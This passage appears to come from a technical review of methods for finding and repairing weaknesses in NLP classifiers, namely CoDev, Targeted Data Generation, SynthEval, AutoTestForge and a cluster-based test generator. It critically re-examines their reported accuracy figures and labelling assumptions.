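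The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from selecting disagreements. GPT-3 could write about bad batteries and good skin cream, but the comparison classifier's examples came only from biased reviews. Labelling a random selection of GPT-3's sentences might also have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

Another experiment does isolate the selection rule, because CoDev chose examples from a fixed collection of unlabelled text, without GPT-3. Khani and Ribeiro compared it with random selection and with uncertainty sampling, an older method that selects the examples with the least certain predictions for labelling. They taught two concepts at once to an NLI model and four to a model of Amazon reviews.

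| Average accuracy across concepts, % | NLI | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 91.6 | 87.9 |
| CoDev's selection | 91.9 | 88.2 |

CoDev's selection beat uncertainty sampling by 0.3 percentage points on each task. Khani and Ribeiro averaged ten runs but don't report how much the runs varied, so the difference may be negligible. In a separate test with only the concept about more specific statements, accuracy started at 23.5%, and CoDev's selection raised it with fewer labels than the other two methods. Selecting disagreements seems a sound way to save labels, but on this evidence it isn't much better than uncertainty sampling, which is simpler and needs no local model. The local models may be more useful for protecting old concepts when a tester adds new ones.

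In a pilot study, four people, three of them with no knowledge of AI, used CoDev for five to seven rounds each. One tested sentiment in sentences about Islam. The classifier labelled all of this person's first examples correctly. The first disagreements between the classifier and the local model then revealed an error in each. The classifier labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative, and the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral.

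In later rounds, the disagreements moved towards cases such as "Alice prays for ISIS", until the participants could no longer decide on the right labels. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the classifier had learned the clear cases. They may be right, but they report no accuracy figures for the pilot. The participants' indecision also suggests that testers may discover what they mean by a concept only while labelling examples.

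### How TDG groups the validation data

AdaTest and CoDev both need starting examples, so somebody has to suspect a weakness before either is useful. *Targeted Data Generation* (TDG; He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) tries to find those examples automatically. It divides the validation data into clusters of similar examples and measures the target model's accuracy on each. A cluster with an unusually high error rate is a candidate for more training data.

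The result depends on what counts as similar, and He and colleagues tried three options. The first used Sentence-BERT, which Weaver also uses and which is independent of the target model. The second used the target model's representation from its second-to-last layer. The third used the same representation but only clustered examples together if they had the same correct label.

They tested the options on three tasks. A BERT model classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, and two RoBERTa-Large models handled Quora question pairs and a two-label version of MNLI, a large NLI dataset. They found clusters in half of each validation set and kept the other half for the final evaluation. To evaluate the clusters, they assigned each example in the second half to the nearest one.

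### Generalization and interference

A high error rate alone doesn't mean that more examples will help. The cluster may be too hard for the model, or training on it may make the model less accurate on other data. TDG estimates both effects before anyone writes new examples. It trains the target model *M* further on a mixture of its original data and part of the cluster to produce a new model *M′*, then estimates each effect from a difference in accuracy between the two models.

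Generalization in Context (GC) is the gain on examples of the cluster that were not used for training:

GC(*c*) = Acc(*M′*, *c*\_val) − Acc(*M*, *c*\_val)

Interference in Context (IC) is the loss on the validation data as a whole:

IC(*c*) = Acc(*M*, *D*\_val) − Acc(*M′*, *D*\_val)

Here *c*\_val is the held-back part of cluster *c*, and *D*\_val is the full validation set. A good cluster has a high GC and an IC near or below zero.

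Suppose a cluster has 80 examples, and TDG trains on 40 of them. The target model gets 24 of the other 40 right, and the new model gets 28. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, so GC is 0.10. On 5,000 validation examples, correct answers fall from 4,670 to 4,665, so IC is 0.001. GC minus IC is 0.099, which makes the cluster look like an excellent choice.

Counted in examples, though, the new model gets four more right in the held-back part of the cluster and five fewer right overall. The two measures are proportions of sets of very different sizes, so subtracting one from the other gives each example in the cluster far more weight than an example elsewhere. A developer may want this weighting if the cluster represents a group of people for whom the classifier works badly, but it is a poor rule for raising overall accuracy.

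GC also tests only one repair, training on more examples of the same kind. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what LLMs know, points out that the same observed weakness can have different causes that need different kinds of training.

### Why the target model's own clusters won

He and colleagues reported the average scores for each kind of cluster, with 35 clusters for SST-2 and 100 for MNLI:

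| Clusters based on | SST-2: GC | SST-2: IC | MNLI: GC | MNLI: IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | −0.0010 | 0.0000 | −0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.0064 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 |
| Target model's representation | 0.0110 | −0.0002 | 0.0280 | −0.0017 |
| The same, with labels | 0.1319 | 0.1930 | 0.0434 | 0.0023 |

With Sentence-BERT embeddings, the errors were scattered across the clusters as if by chance, because reviews about the same subject aren't necessarily equally hard for the classifier. The target model's own representation groups texts that the model processes similarly, so the errors were concentrated in a few clusters, and most clusters had few or none. Training on the high-error clusters helped without lowering overall accuracy.

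Adding the correct labels produced clusters in which the model got everything right or everything wrong. These clusters had the highest GC, but probably only because the model could improve on them by favoring one label. For example, if every example in a cluster is positive and the model labels them all negative, it only has to predict "positive" more often. This seems to have happened on SST-2, since overall accuracy fell by 19.3 percentage points.

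The case for clusters without labels is less clear on MNLI. TDG is supposed to choose the kind of cluster with the highest average GC minus average IC, and on MNLI clusters with labels score higher (0.0411 against 0.0297). He et al. rejected them for high interference, but the loss in overall accuracy was only 0.23 percentage points. Their concern about unbalanced labels is reasonable, but the choice was a judgement that went against their formula.

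According to the paper's abstract, TDG estimates the benefit and harm for each subgroup and selects the most promising ones. But in the procedure that He and colleagues describe, TDG uses the average GC and IC only to choose a representation. It then picks individual clusters by their error rates, so it could choose a cluster whose own GC was zero.

### Why TDG rejected the Quora data

On the Quora pairs, every kind of clustering had very high interference, though the paper doesn't give the figures. A trial with new training data brought no clear benefit. When He and colleagues read the clusters, they found similar pairs with contradictory labels. The dataset counts "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" A model trained on a cluster labelled one way will do worse on similar pairs labelled the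 other way. He and colleagues concluded that the data needed cleaning before anyone added to it.

Yet AdaTest's repairs to a Quora classifier fixed 11 test types. The difference is probably in the labels, because AdaTest's testers applied one consistent rule to each test type, whereas TDG's clusters use the labels chosen by the dataset's annotators. This could also help explain why AdaTest's repairs lowered accuracy on the Quora validation set, since a consistent rule will contradict some inconsistent labels.

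Label noise is a problem for any method that looks for clusters of errors, because wrong labels look like errors by the model. On the two worst MNLI clusters, the target model's accuracy was about 52% and 54%, which is close to what random labels would produce with two possible labels. The labels on some of the examples that He and colleagues give are also debatable. The dataset labels "He is very cocky" as following from "He seemed too self-assured", although seeming self-assured is weaker than being cocky.

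### Twelve people with 90 minutes each

For the main experiment, He and colleagues recruited 12 people from universities and industry who had experience with systems such as GPT-3. Each person worked on one weak cluster for 90 minutes. Two of the clusters came from SST-2 and ten from MNLI.

Participants began by reading the sentences in their cluster, which they could rename or split into smaller groups. The sentences then served as the first prompt for GPT-3. As in CoDev, a local model was trained on the cluster, and the interface marked suggestions on which the local and target models disagreed. If the local model was wrong, participants corrected the suggestion's label and added it to the cluster. They also added suggestions that the local model got right and the target model got wrong. They had to update the target model at least once, so that they would look for failures that remained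 after some training.

He and colleagues then fine-tuned the target model on each person's data separately and on everyone's data for the task combined. They compared the results with two methods that use no human labels. Reweighting changes the training objective to improve the worst cluster, and paraphrasing adds automatic rewordings of the cluster's sentences.

| Accuracy, % | SST-2: weak clusters | SST-2: overall | MNLI: weak clusters | MNLI: overall |
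|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 81.45 | 93.77 | 60.57 | 93.46 |
| Reweighting | 80.37 | 93.49 | 58.57 | 93.46 |
| Paraphrasing | 80.02 | 92.26 | 53.32 | 86.45 |
| TDG, each cluster alone | 83.60 | – | 65.03 | – |
| TDG, all data together | 83.00 | 94.32 | 64.85 | 93.62 |

TDG had the best average in every column, but the SST-2 gains are tiny. The overall gain of 0.55 percentage points is between two and three of the 436 sentences in the held-out half of the data. The gain of 2.15 points within the two clusters is at most about three sentences. The target model made about 27 errors on the held-out half, so clusters with error rates of 18% to 19% can contain at most about 150 sentences.

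On MNLI, the overall gain of 0.16 points amounts to about eight more correct answers out of 4,908. He et al. attribute this small gain to the size of the clusters, which average 88 examples. But ten clusters of that size contain 880 examples, and a gain of 4.28 points in each would add about 38 correct answers. Either the gains were mostly in the smallest clusters, or the model got worse on other examples.

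The results for individual clusters support the first possibility, at least in part:

| MNLI cluster | Before, % | Augmented alone, % | All data together, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.85 | 51.85 | 59.26 |
| 2 | 53.57 | 53.57 | 53.57 |
| 3 | 53.85 | 61.54 | 64.28 |
| 4 | 54.84 | 67.74 | 61.29 |
| 5 | 55.56 | 66.67 | 55.56 |
| 6 | 58.82 | 64.71 | 64.71 |
| 7 | 65.71 | 65.71 | 74.28 |
| 8 | 66.56 | 75.68 | 68.18 |
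| 9 | 68.75 | 66.67 | 68.75 |
| 10 | 76.19 | 76.19 | 78.57 |

The paper doesn't list the size of each cluster, but the percentages give some clues. In the first cluster, the rise from 51.85% to 59.26% fits a change from 14 to 16 right answers out of 27. In the fifth, the rise from 55.56% to 66.67% fits a change from five to six out of nine. The average counts every cluster equally, so if the fifth really has nine examples, a single right answer accounts for a quarter of the 4.46-point gain from augmenting clusters alone. (Multiples of these sizes would fit too.)

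The table in *Targeted Data Generation* shows that combining all the data improved seven clusters and left the second, fifth and ninth unchanged, although the paper states that every cluster improved. When the researchers augmented each cluster alone, five improved, four stayed the same and one got worse.

He and colleagues also conclude that TDG improved the clusters "without interference", but the fourth, fifth and eighth clusters did better with their own data alone than with all the data together. For MNLI, the clusters interfered so much that the original training data had to be given twice the weight of the new data. IC measures damage to the whole validation set, so it can miss damage to one small cluster, which CoDev's checks against old local models are meant to catch.

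### Is it the clusters or the new sentences?

He et al. also tested the two halves of TDG separately, but only on SST-2. When they trained on the original sentences from the weak clusters without any from GPT-3, average accuracy on those clusters fell from 81.45% to 80.45%. When participants' starting sentences came from random validation data instead of weak clusters, it fell to 78.91%, and overall accuracy dropped from 93.77% to 93.17%.

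This fits the idea that both parts are necessary, and that GPT-3's sentences can do harm when nobody has chosen a good starting point. But the two clusters contain at most about 150 sentences, so the gap between the full method and the version with random starting points is no more than about seven sentences. Each cluster also had only one participant, so a good result could be due to either the cluster or the tester. Averaging over five training runs doesn't resolve this, because the runs reuse the same participants' data.

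TDG used 18 hours of people's time, while reweighting and paraphrasing used none. The other comparisons leave out the most practical alternative, which is to spend the same 18 hours labelling ordinary reviews or using AdaTest with topics chosen by an expert. Either might have achieved as much. He and colleagues recommend TDG only as a last step for a model that is already accurate. If a model has many weak clusters, they advise improving its general training first.

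### From a cluster to a test type

A cluster is a list of examples, so someone has to work out what they have in common. The Targeted Data Generation paper describes one SST-2 cluster as reviews with mixed sentiments, one of which dominates. The classifier labelled one of these reviews negative because it called a horror film humourless and flawed, although the review went on to praise the film. In one MNLI cluster, the classifier treated suspicions as facts, accepting that communists had infiltrated Washington because many Americans suspected it. In another, it confused statements about one person with statements about everyone, as in "Pray be seated, mademoiselle" and "Please, everyone be seated."

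These descriptions would make useful test types, and a tester might not have thought of them. But they are interpretations, illustrated with two examples each, and He and colleagues did not check how many of the other examples in each cluster fit. A tester could check a description by writing new tests from it alone and measuring the failure rate. If the classifier does well on those tests, the description is probably wrong or too broad.

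TDG can find a weakness only if the validation data contain examples of it. Film reviews rarely contain sentences like CheckList's "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", so such sentences would be unlikely to form their own cluster and reveal a problem. A tester who already suspects a problem with them can give CoDev a few examples and have GPT-3 write more.

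## SynthEval: finding test types from disagreement between two models

In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 100,000 new sentences, compared two models' predictions on each, and then read the sentences on which the predictions differed most. This way of looking for weaknesses relies on neither validation data, which TDG uses, nor a tester's suspicion, which CoDev uses. A person names the test types after seeing what went wrong.

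### From five words to a template

Zhao and colleagues generated sentences with LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. Without guidance, an LLM tends to produce similar sentences, so they supplied the openings. For the sentiment task, they took the first five words of 100,000 sentences sampled from IMDb's training reviews and had LLaMA continue each one. They let it pick any next word, however improbable, which makes the text more varied but stranger. LLaMA didn't mark where its sentences ended, so a separate model cut each continuation after the first sentence.

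These sentences have no labels, so SynthEval needs something else to compare the target model with. It uses LLaMA again, this time as a classifier with four labelled examples in its prompt. This is the reference model. For each sentence, SynthEval takes the label that the target model prefers and calculates

gap = |*p*(target) − *p*(reference)|,

where the two values are the probabilities that the models give to that label. If the target model is 98% sure that a sentence is positive and LLaMA gives "positive" 5%, the gap is 0.93. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the models still prefer different labels, but the gap is only 0.10. SynthEval keeps the 10,000 sentences with the largest gaps.

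Unlike CoDev's local models, the reference model covers the whole task, and nobody corrects it along the way.

In the last stage, people list the most frequent word sequences among the 10,000 sentences, read the sentences that share one, and look for a consistent error. They also read sentences individually, especially those with the largest gaps. When they think they know the cause of an error, they write a simple template that isolates it and run the target model on the sentences it generates. Since they know the right label for these sentences, they can use the failure rate to check their guess.

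A phrase that is frequent among the 10,000 sentences may just be frequent in film reviews, and Zhao and colleagues don't report comparing its frequency with that in the other 90,000. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tries a method that includes such a comparison, giving GPT-4o both the questions a model got wrong and those it got right, and asking it to describe the difference. Using this method in SynthEval would also automate the step that requires the most judgement.

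### Twelve sentiment templates

Zhao and colleagues tested two sentiment classifiers. One is a RoBERTa-Large model fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets, with an accuracy of 92.4% on the SST-2 validation set. The other is a DistilBERT model, which is much smaller, fine-tuned on SST-2 alone, with 91.0%. From the sentences on which these models disagreed with LLaMA, the annotators derived 12 patterns. Most have a version with positive words and one with negative words. These are some of the results:

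| Example (expected label) | DistilBERT, % correct | RoBERTa, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| This book is not awful. (positive) | 99.79 | 100.00 |
| I don't think this book is awful. (positive) | 46.92 | 70.52 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't nice. (positive) | 0.00 | 76.87 |
| I thought this book was awful. I was wrong. (positive) | 2.78 | 10.17 |
| I thought this book was nice. I was wrong. (negative) | 44.84 | 57.29 |
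| I was wrong. I thought this book was awful. (positive) | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| I was wrong. I thought this book was nice. (negative) | 6.03 | 10.86 |
| There can't be any better book than this one. (positive) | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| I was blown away by this book. (positive) | 0.00 | 98.80 |
| This book is a perfect little atrocity... (negative) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's headline result, 10.17%, comes from a template with slots for the noun, the negative adjective and the revision ("I was wrong." and eight other phrases), which together produce 12,699 sentences. On another template, Reversal #1, RoBERTa fails 3,731 of 4,814 sentences, an accuracy of 22.5%. Reversal #1 always ends with "But I was wrong." The number of sentences implies that its list of adjectives is also different, so the higher score can't be attributed to the word "but".

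The expected label for the headline template is somewhat doubtful, because someone who was wrong to think a book awful might now find it average. The negative label for "I was wrong. I thought this book was nice." is harder to dispute, and RoBERTa got 89% of 26,892 such sentences wrong. When the revision comes first, the classifier seems to rely almost entirely on the adjective, since a model that used only the adjective would score 0% on both versions.

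When the revision comes last, the models do better on withdrawn praise than on withdrawn criticism. Zhao and colleagues write that both models are "highly accurate" on the withdrawn praise, but their table gives 44.84% and 57.29%. They suggest that film critics more often start with praise and then reverse it, so the training data contain more examples of this order. Another possible reason is that "wrong" is itself a negative word, so it would push a classifier towards a negative label, which is correct only when the withdrawn opinion was praise.

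The two classifiers differ by only 1.4 percentage points on SST-2, but their weaknesses are very different. If a model fails a pattern when it gets more than 20% (the threshold in the AdaTest experiments) of either version wrong, DistilBERT fails 11 of the 12 patterns and RoBERTa fails five. DistilBERT can't handle comparatives such as "There can't be any better book than this one", but RoBERTa has no trouble with them. RoBERTa's larger size and its 15 training datasets could both have helped, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

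The twelve patterns represent fewer than twelve distinct weaknesses. Three are rewordings of "I can't find anything awful to say about this book", and both models score above 99% on the simplest negation. DistilBERT consistently misreads "was blown away", though Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to a model with over 92% accuracy. Only RoBERTa is that accurate, and it got 82 of the 83 test sentences right.

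### Toxicity and a failure that came from the generator

For the second task, the openings came from ToxiGen, and the target models were a RoBERTa-Large and a DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned on it. Their accuracies on its test set were 77.6% and 67.7%, compared with 83.0% for LLaMA. Zhao and colleagues report eight patterns. Several of the templates begin with a statement that people of a certain nationality should die, and then alter it:

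| Kind of sentence (expected label) | DistilBERT, % correct | RoBERTa, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| The hateful statement alone (toxic) | 12.75 | 100.00 |
| With a typo in the verb (toxic) | 0.70 | 92.75 |
| Followed by a rejection of it (non-toxic) | 88.07 | 11.36 |
| Followed by a long string of symbols (toxic) | 0.00 | 5.85 |
| Preceded by a long string of symbols (toxic) | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| "This book is awful." (non-toxic) | 0.00 | 8.99 |

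DistilBERT scored 88.07% on rejected hate, but it also labelled 87.25% of the same statements non-toxic when nobody rejected them. The added words made almost no difference, so the high score doesn't show that DistilBERT can interpret the rejection. RoBERTa detects the hateful statement but doesn't account for the rejection. HateCheck had already found this weakness in other classifiers, so SynthEval rediscovered a known test type without anyone suggesting it.

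RoBERTa's worst failure depends on the length of the string. The strings in the table have 60 to 70 non-alphabetic characters, which makes them longer than the sentence they accompany. When Zhao and colleagues shortened them to 10 characters, RoBERTa's accuracy returned to 100%. They suggest that the meaningless characters in the long strings may overwhelm the rest of the input.

This test came from a fault in the generator, which sometimes added random characters to the end of its sentences. *ToxiLab* (2024) reports similar strings in toxic text from other open models. The test may still be useful because somebody could add a line of symbols to a post to get it past a filter, but it shows little about how RoBERTa handles ordinary language.

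Zhao and colleagues say that short strings had little effect on DistilBERT, but its reported accuracy was 83.7% with the strings and 12.75% without them. Unless the follow-up used different sentences, one of these figures must be wrong.

Some of the expected labels are also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues inserted several hundred terms from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs into harmless sentences and counted every "non-toxic" prediction as an error. Both models scored close to zero on most of the terms. But the list includes "Apple" and "Ann", and "non-toxic" is the correct label for a sentence like "Ann forgot her lunch". The researchers acknowledge that such words have innocent meanings but keep them in the results.

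### How often the target model is the one that is wrong

When the two models disagree, the target model isn't always wrong. If the models make their errors independently, the benchmark accuracies give a rough estimate of how often the target is wrong when they disagree.

Take RoBERTa on sentiment, with an accuracy of 92.4%, and LLaMA, with 93.0%. Out of 100,000 sentences, RoBERTa alone would be wrong on 7.6% × 93.0%, which is about 7,070. LLaMA alone would be wrong on 92.4% × 7.0%, or about 6,470. They would disagree on the sum, about 13,540, and RoBERTa would be wrong in 52% of those cases. In general, if the target model's error rate is *a* and the reference model's is *b*, its share of the disagreements is

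*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

Both models would be wrong on another 530 or so sentences, which never appear in the list because the models agree on them. The same calculation for all four target models gives:

| Target model | Its accuracy | LLaMA's accuracy | Target wrong when they disagree | Target's errors never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 92.4% | 93.0% | 52% | 7% |
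| DistilBERT, sentiment | 91.0% | 93.0% | 57% | 7% |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 77.6% | 83.0% | 58% | 17% |
| DistilBERT, toxicity | 67.7% | 83.0% | 70% | 17% |

These percentages are calculations based on an assumption, not measurements. The accuracies come from benchmarks, and the models may do better or worse on sentences that LLaMA wrote. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), toxicity detection models were 20% more accurate on text written by GPT-3 than by people.

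The formula shows when the method is likely to work. A disagreement usually means the target model has failed if the reference model is much better, but if the reference model is worse, most disagreements are its own mistakes. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared prompted LLMs with a simple classifier trained on the full data of each task. The trained classifier was much better on three of the four tasks, especially those with many labels, but GPT-4 was better on sentiment, which makes sentiment a favourable case for SynthEval.

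### Errors that both models share

The assumption that the models' errors are independent is too optimistic, because some texts are hard for any model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with prompted LLMs on political texts. Of the texts that at least one model got wrong, both got an average of 24% wrong on one dataset and 27% on another. Independent errors would have produced 13% and 12%.

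A small study of product reviews comes closer to SynthEval's sentiment task. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, tested an encoder and three LLMs from early 2026 on 500 French and 500 Japanese reviews. The encoder made 97 errors. The reported overlaps of 23.7% to 24.7% correspond to 23 or 24 of these, so each LLM shared about a quarter of them. If the errors had been independent, the share would have been about 4%, the LLMs' own error rate. With one of these LLMs as the reference model, SynthEval would have missed about a quarter of the encoder's failures.

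The same counts also show the benefit of a better reference. The LLMs were about 96% accurate and the encoder about 90%, and the encoder was the one at fault in 79% to 86% of the disagreements. (This encoder had not been fine-tuned on sentiment, so a specialised classifier would probably have made fewer errors.)

Shared errors matter more for finding test types than for counting failures. If the missed sentences were a random quarter, the rest would still reveal every common weakness, but a construction that both models misread could be missing from the list of test types altogether. SynthEval may be particularly prone to this because LLaMA also wrote the sentences, and it is unlikely to write many examples of a construction it handles badly. LLaMA's accuracy on the finished templates would have given some idea of which constructions those are, but Zhao and colleagues report only the target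 models' results.

Having several LLMs vote on the reference answer helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In one dataset that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera examined, of tweets labelled as civil or uncivil, all five LLMs were wrong about 298 tweets, and RoBERTa was right about 182 of those. Using the LLMs' unanimous vote as the reference would have counted those 182 correct answers as failures.

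### Disagreements that are not failures

The reference model's mistakes can also look like a test type. In the French reviews, each LLM made at least seven times as many errors on positive reviews as on negative ones, and 67% to 79% of the positive reviews it got wrong contained words such as "mais" ("but") or "malheureusement" ("unfortunately"). When the models disagreed on reviews with these words, the encoder was often right, but someone who listed the frequent phrases without reading the reviews might conclude that the encoder has trouble with "mais".

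An LLM may also lack knowledge that the target model learned from its training data. *Best of Both Worlds* examines 100 survey answers that its RoBERTa-based classifier labeled correctly and GPT-3.5 labeled incorrectly. In 35 cases, the answer was very short or required knowledge of the domain. For example, GPT-3.5 classified the one-word answer "Snack" as no complaint, but in this survey it was a complaint about benefits. In another 42 cases, GPT-3.5's label was at the wrong level of detail.

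Sometimes the LLM lacks only a rule that the annotators followed. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) describes a model that received the label "Incitement to Violence" without the annotators' rule for using it. The model read the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. SynthEval's toxicity prompt has a similar weakness. It asks whether a text contains "hate speech or offensive language" and gives four examples, but it doesn't state ToxiGen's criteria for labeling a text toxic.

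Other sentences have no clear right answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, found that all models made most of their errors on comments that had divided the annotators. A list of disagreements is likely to include such comments, and a tester who counts them as failures would mistake ambiguity in the task for a weakness in the classifier.

### What ranking and reading can correct

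SynthEval ranks the disagreements before anyone reads them. A fine-tuned classifier often gives probabilities near 0 or 1 even when it is wrong, so the gap between the two models depends mostly on how confident LLaMA is in the opposite label. If LLaMA is right more often when it is confident, the target model's real failures will tend to rank above LLaMA's own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the top-ranked sentences were real failures.

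For RoBERTa on sentiment, the ranking can't have helped much. If errors were independent, the two models would disagree on about 13,540 sentences. SynthEval keeps 10,000, so it discards only about a quarter of them. Even a perfect ranking would include 2,930 sentences that RoBERTa got right, along with all 7,070 of its detectable failures. On toxicity, the models would disagree on about 31,800 sentences, so keeping 10,000 is much more selective.

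The human stage does more to correct the errors. A person who reads a flagged sentence can see which model is wrong and can drop the sentence if neither label is clearly right. The template provides a second check, because the person sets the expected label and the failure rate depends only on the target model's answers. LLaMA's mistakes can therefore affect which weaknesses people notice, but not the failure rates measured for them. The 10.17% would stand even if half of the 10,000 flagged sentences had been false alarms.

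The filter also makes up for a common problem with generated tests, which is that they are too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had LLMs write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions were often valid, but they were easier for LLMs than the human-written originals. SynthEval can still work if its generator writes mostly easy sentences, because the filter discards nine out of ten.

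Zhao and colleagues tried the method only on tasks with two labels. With a third label, such as "neutral", the gap on the target model's preferred label no longer captures the full difference between the models. They suggest using KL divergence instead, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and takes every label into account.

### Irony, simile and the reading time

Some of the failures the annotators found did not become test types. For example, one sentence called it "a mystery" why a film's producers had cast Nicolas Cage. DistilBERT classified it as positive, and its positive score differed from LLaMA's by 69 percentage points. The classifiers often misclassified irony like this, but Zhao and colleagues could not turn it into a template. The irony depends on what the whole sentence implies about the casting, and swapping in other nouns and adjectives would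 usually destroy it.

The researchers had the same problem with similes in the toxicity task. Their example compares a disabled person to school lockers that look nice but are hard to use. They consider it toxic, but the classifiers did not flag it. The sentence rambles, though, and much of it is about the lockers' doors, so people might well disagree about the label. Without a template, there is no failure rate to show whether the classifiers misread similes in general or just had trouble with this sentence.

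SynthEval's final list therefore favours weaknesses that a fixed phrase can trigger. "A perfect little atrocity" became a test type because it is easy to repeat with 83 different nouns, although few people will write it. Irony is far more common in reviews. A tester could keep irony as a test type by having a generator write separate ironic sentences, as TestAug and GPT-HateCheck do for their types, but would then have to check each sentence's label.

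Zhao and colleagues present SynthEval as a way to reduce human work, but they don't measure that work. They write that annotators analysed the 10,000 sentences with the largest gaps, but not how many annotators there were, how long they took or how many sentences they read individually. At five seconds each, reading the whole list would take nearly 14 hours, and each new target model has its own list. Grouping sentences by shared phrases must shorten this considerably, but it also makes annotators more likely to find weaknesses tied to a recurring phrase. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some patterns.

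## AutoTestForge and BTC-SAM: generating whole test suites automatically

With SynthEval, people set the expected label when they turn a suspected weakness into a template. Three other systems from 2024 and 2025 generate the whole test suite automatically, so they need another source of labels. A pipeline from the bank Wells Fargo starts with the labels in a developer's own data. AutoTestForge has five classifiers vote on each label. BTC-SAM compares the target model's outputs on matching sentences, so it needs no sentiment labels.

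### Tests from clusters of a developer's texts

In *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, Li, Singh and colleagues (2024) used software to group about 33,000 Amazon reviews by meaning into five clusters, which closely matched the five product categories. The software then picked ten representative reviews from each cluster, favouring typical vocabulary and penalising similarity to reviews already picked. Without the penalty, the selected music reviews included both "Great album Great album" and "Five Stars Great album".

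Llama 2 7B, the generator, turned each representative review into about four one-sentence reviews and named the topic of each. For example, it turned a complaint about an expensive Lego set into "Tiny box for the price! Not worth it." One run produced about 200 tests.

The quickest way to label these tests is to copy the label of the original review, but this fails when a review contains both praise and criticism. A negative review might say that a toy is well made but too expensive. The generator could turn the first half into a sentence that only praises the toy, which would then be labeled negative. Li and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 label the tests and checked its labels by hand. They found only ten mistakes, mostly in sentences with mixed feelings, and removed those sentences.

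They tested two encoders and two simpler classifiers that rely on word frequencies:

| Accuracy, % | Held-out reviews | Generated tests | Generated tests and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.83 | 86.44 | 82.44 |
| LightGBM | 91.66 | 80.30 | 74.73 |
| DistilBERT | 95.18 | 94.28 | 94.09 |
| BERT | 95.83 | 95.97 | 95.79 |

Li and colleagues assumed that Llama 2's paraphrases kept their labels. BERT's high score on the same paraphrases suggests that most did, so the simpler classifiers' drops in score are probably real. But the tests revealed almost nothing about the encoders. On the tests made from training reviews, BERT scored between 96.5% and 97.5% on each of four topics.

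This is probably a result of the design, because representative reviews contain typical language and the generator reduces them to short sentences with one opinion each. TDG also clusters a developer's data, but it looks for clusters where the target model makes many errors.

### How AutoTestForge builds a suite

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, start from a task description instead of existing texts. They applied the method to sentiment analysis and to deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The generators were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all since overtaken. The process has six steps:

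1. A person writes a prompt that specifies the task, the expected label and a setting, such as film reviews. The generator responds with six descriptions of sentence structures for each label. The sentiment prompt tells it to draw on negation, coreference, logic, semantic roles or the order of events.
2. For each description, the generator writes three templates with word lists. It also rates their fluency and returns only those it gives at least 9.5 out of 10.
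3. CheckList's software fills the slots to make 500 sentences per template. AutoTestForge takes a fifth of these, hides five words in each and has RoBERTa suggest replacements.
4. Five classifiers vote on the expected labels.
5. AutoTestForge extends the suite in three ways. It swaps words for synonyms or for more general or specific terms, inserts details such as a person's religion or nationality, and adds typos and adversarial attacks, which are small edits meant to make a classifier fail.
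6. The classifiers vote again, under a looser rule.

The expected label comes from the request in step 1, so it is right only if the generator followed that request and no later change altered the meaning. RoBERTa could turn "The film was not dull" into "The film was not good", which reverses the sentiment. Xing and colleagues acknowledge a milder case in step 5, where "a delicious food" becomes "an acceptable food". To limit such changes, they reject replacements that RoBERTa scores very differently from the original word. But "good" and "dull" can both fit the same sentence well, so the check is weak protection against a changed label.

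### What a vote can and cannot catch

The voters are fine-tuned classifiers, and each votes for the expected label if its own prediction matches it. AutoTestForge then treats the test as follows:

| Votes for the expected label | First vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Drop as too easy | Drop |
| 3 or 4 | Keep | Keep |
| 0 to 2 | Have GPT-3.5 Turbo revise it, then keep | Keep |

Suppose "The film was not good" has inherited the incorrect label positive. All five classifiers correctly predict negative, so the label gets no votes and GPT-3.5 Turbo revises the test.

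Suppose the generator labels "I thought this film was awful. I was wrong." as negative. Four classifiers also predict negative because of the word "awful", while the fifth correctly predicts positive. The wrong label gets four votes, so the test stays in the suite and the fifth classifier's correct answer counts as a failure. If the generator had chosen the right label, it would have received only one vote, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would have revised a valid test that four classifiers fail. SynthEval's RoBERTa model got only about 10% of such sentences right, so a majority of classifiers could easily be wrong about them.

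If five classifiers were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time. But if all five misread one sentence in twenty, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, and adding more classifiers with the same weakness doesn't help. Behavioural tests worsen this problem because they deliberately use sentences that classifiers tend to misread. Four of the five sentiment classifiers in the vote were trained on film reviews, so they are likely to share some weaknesses.

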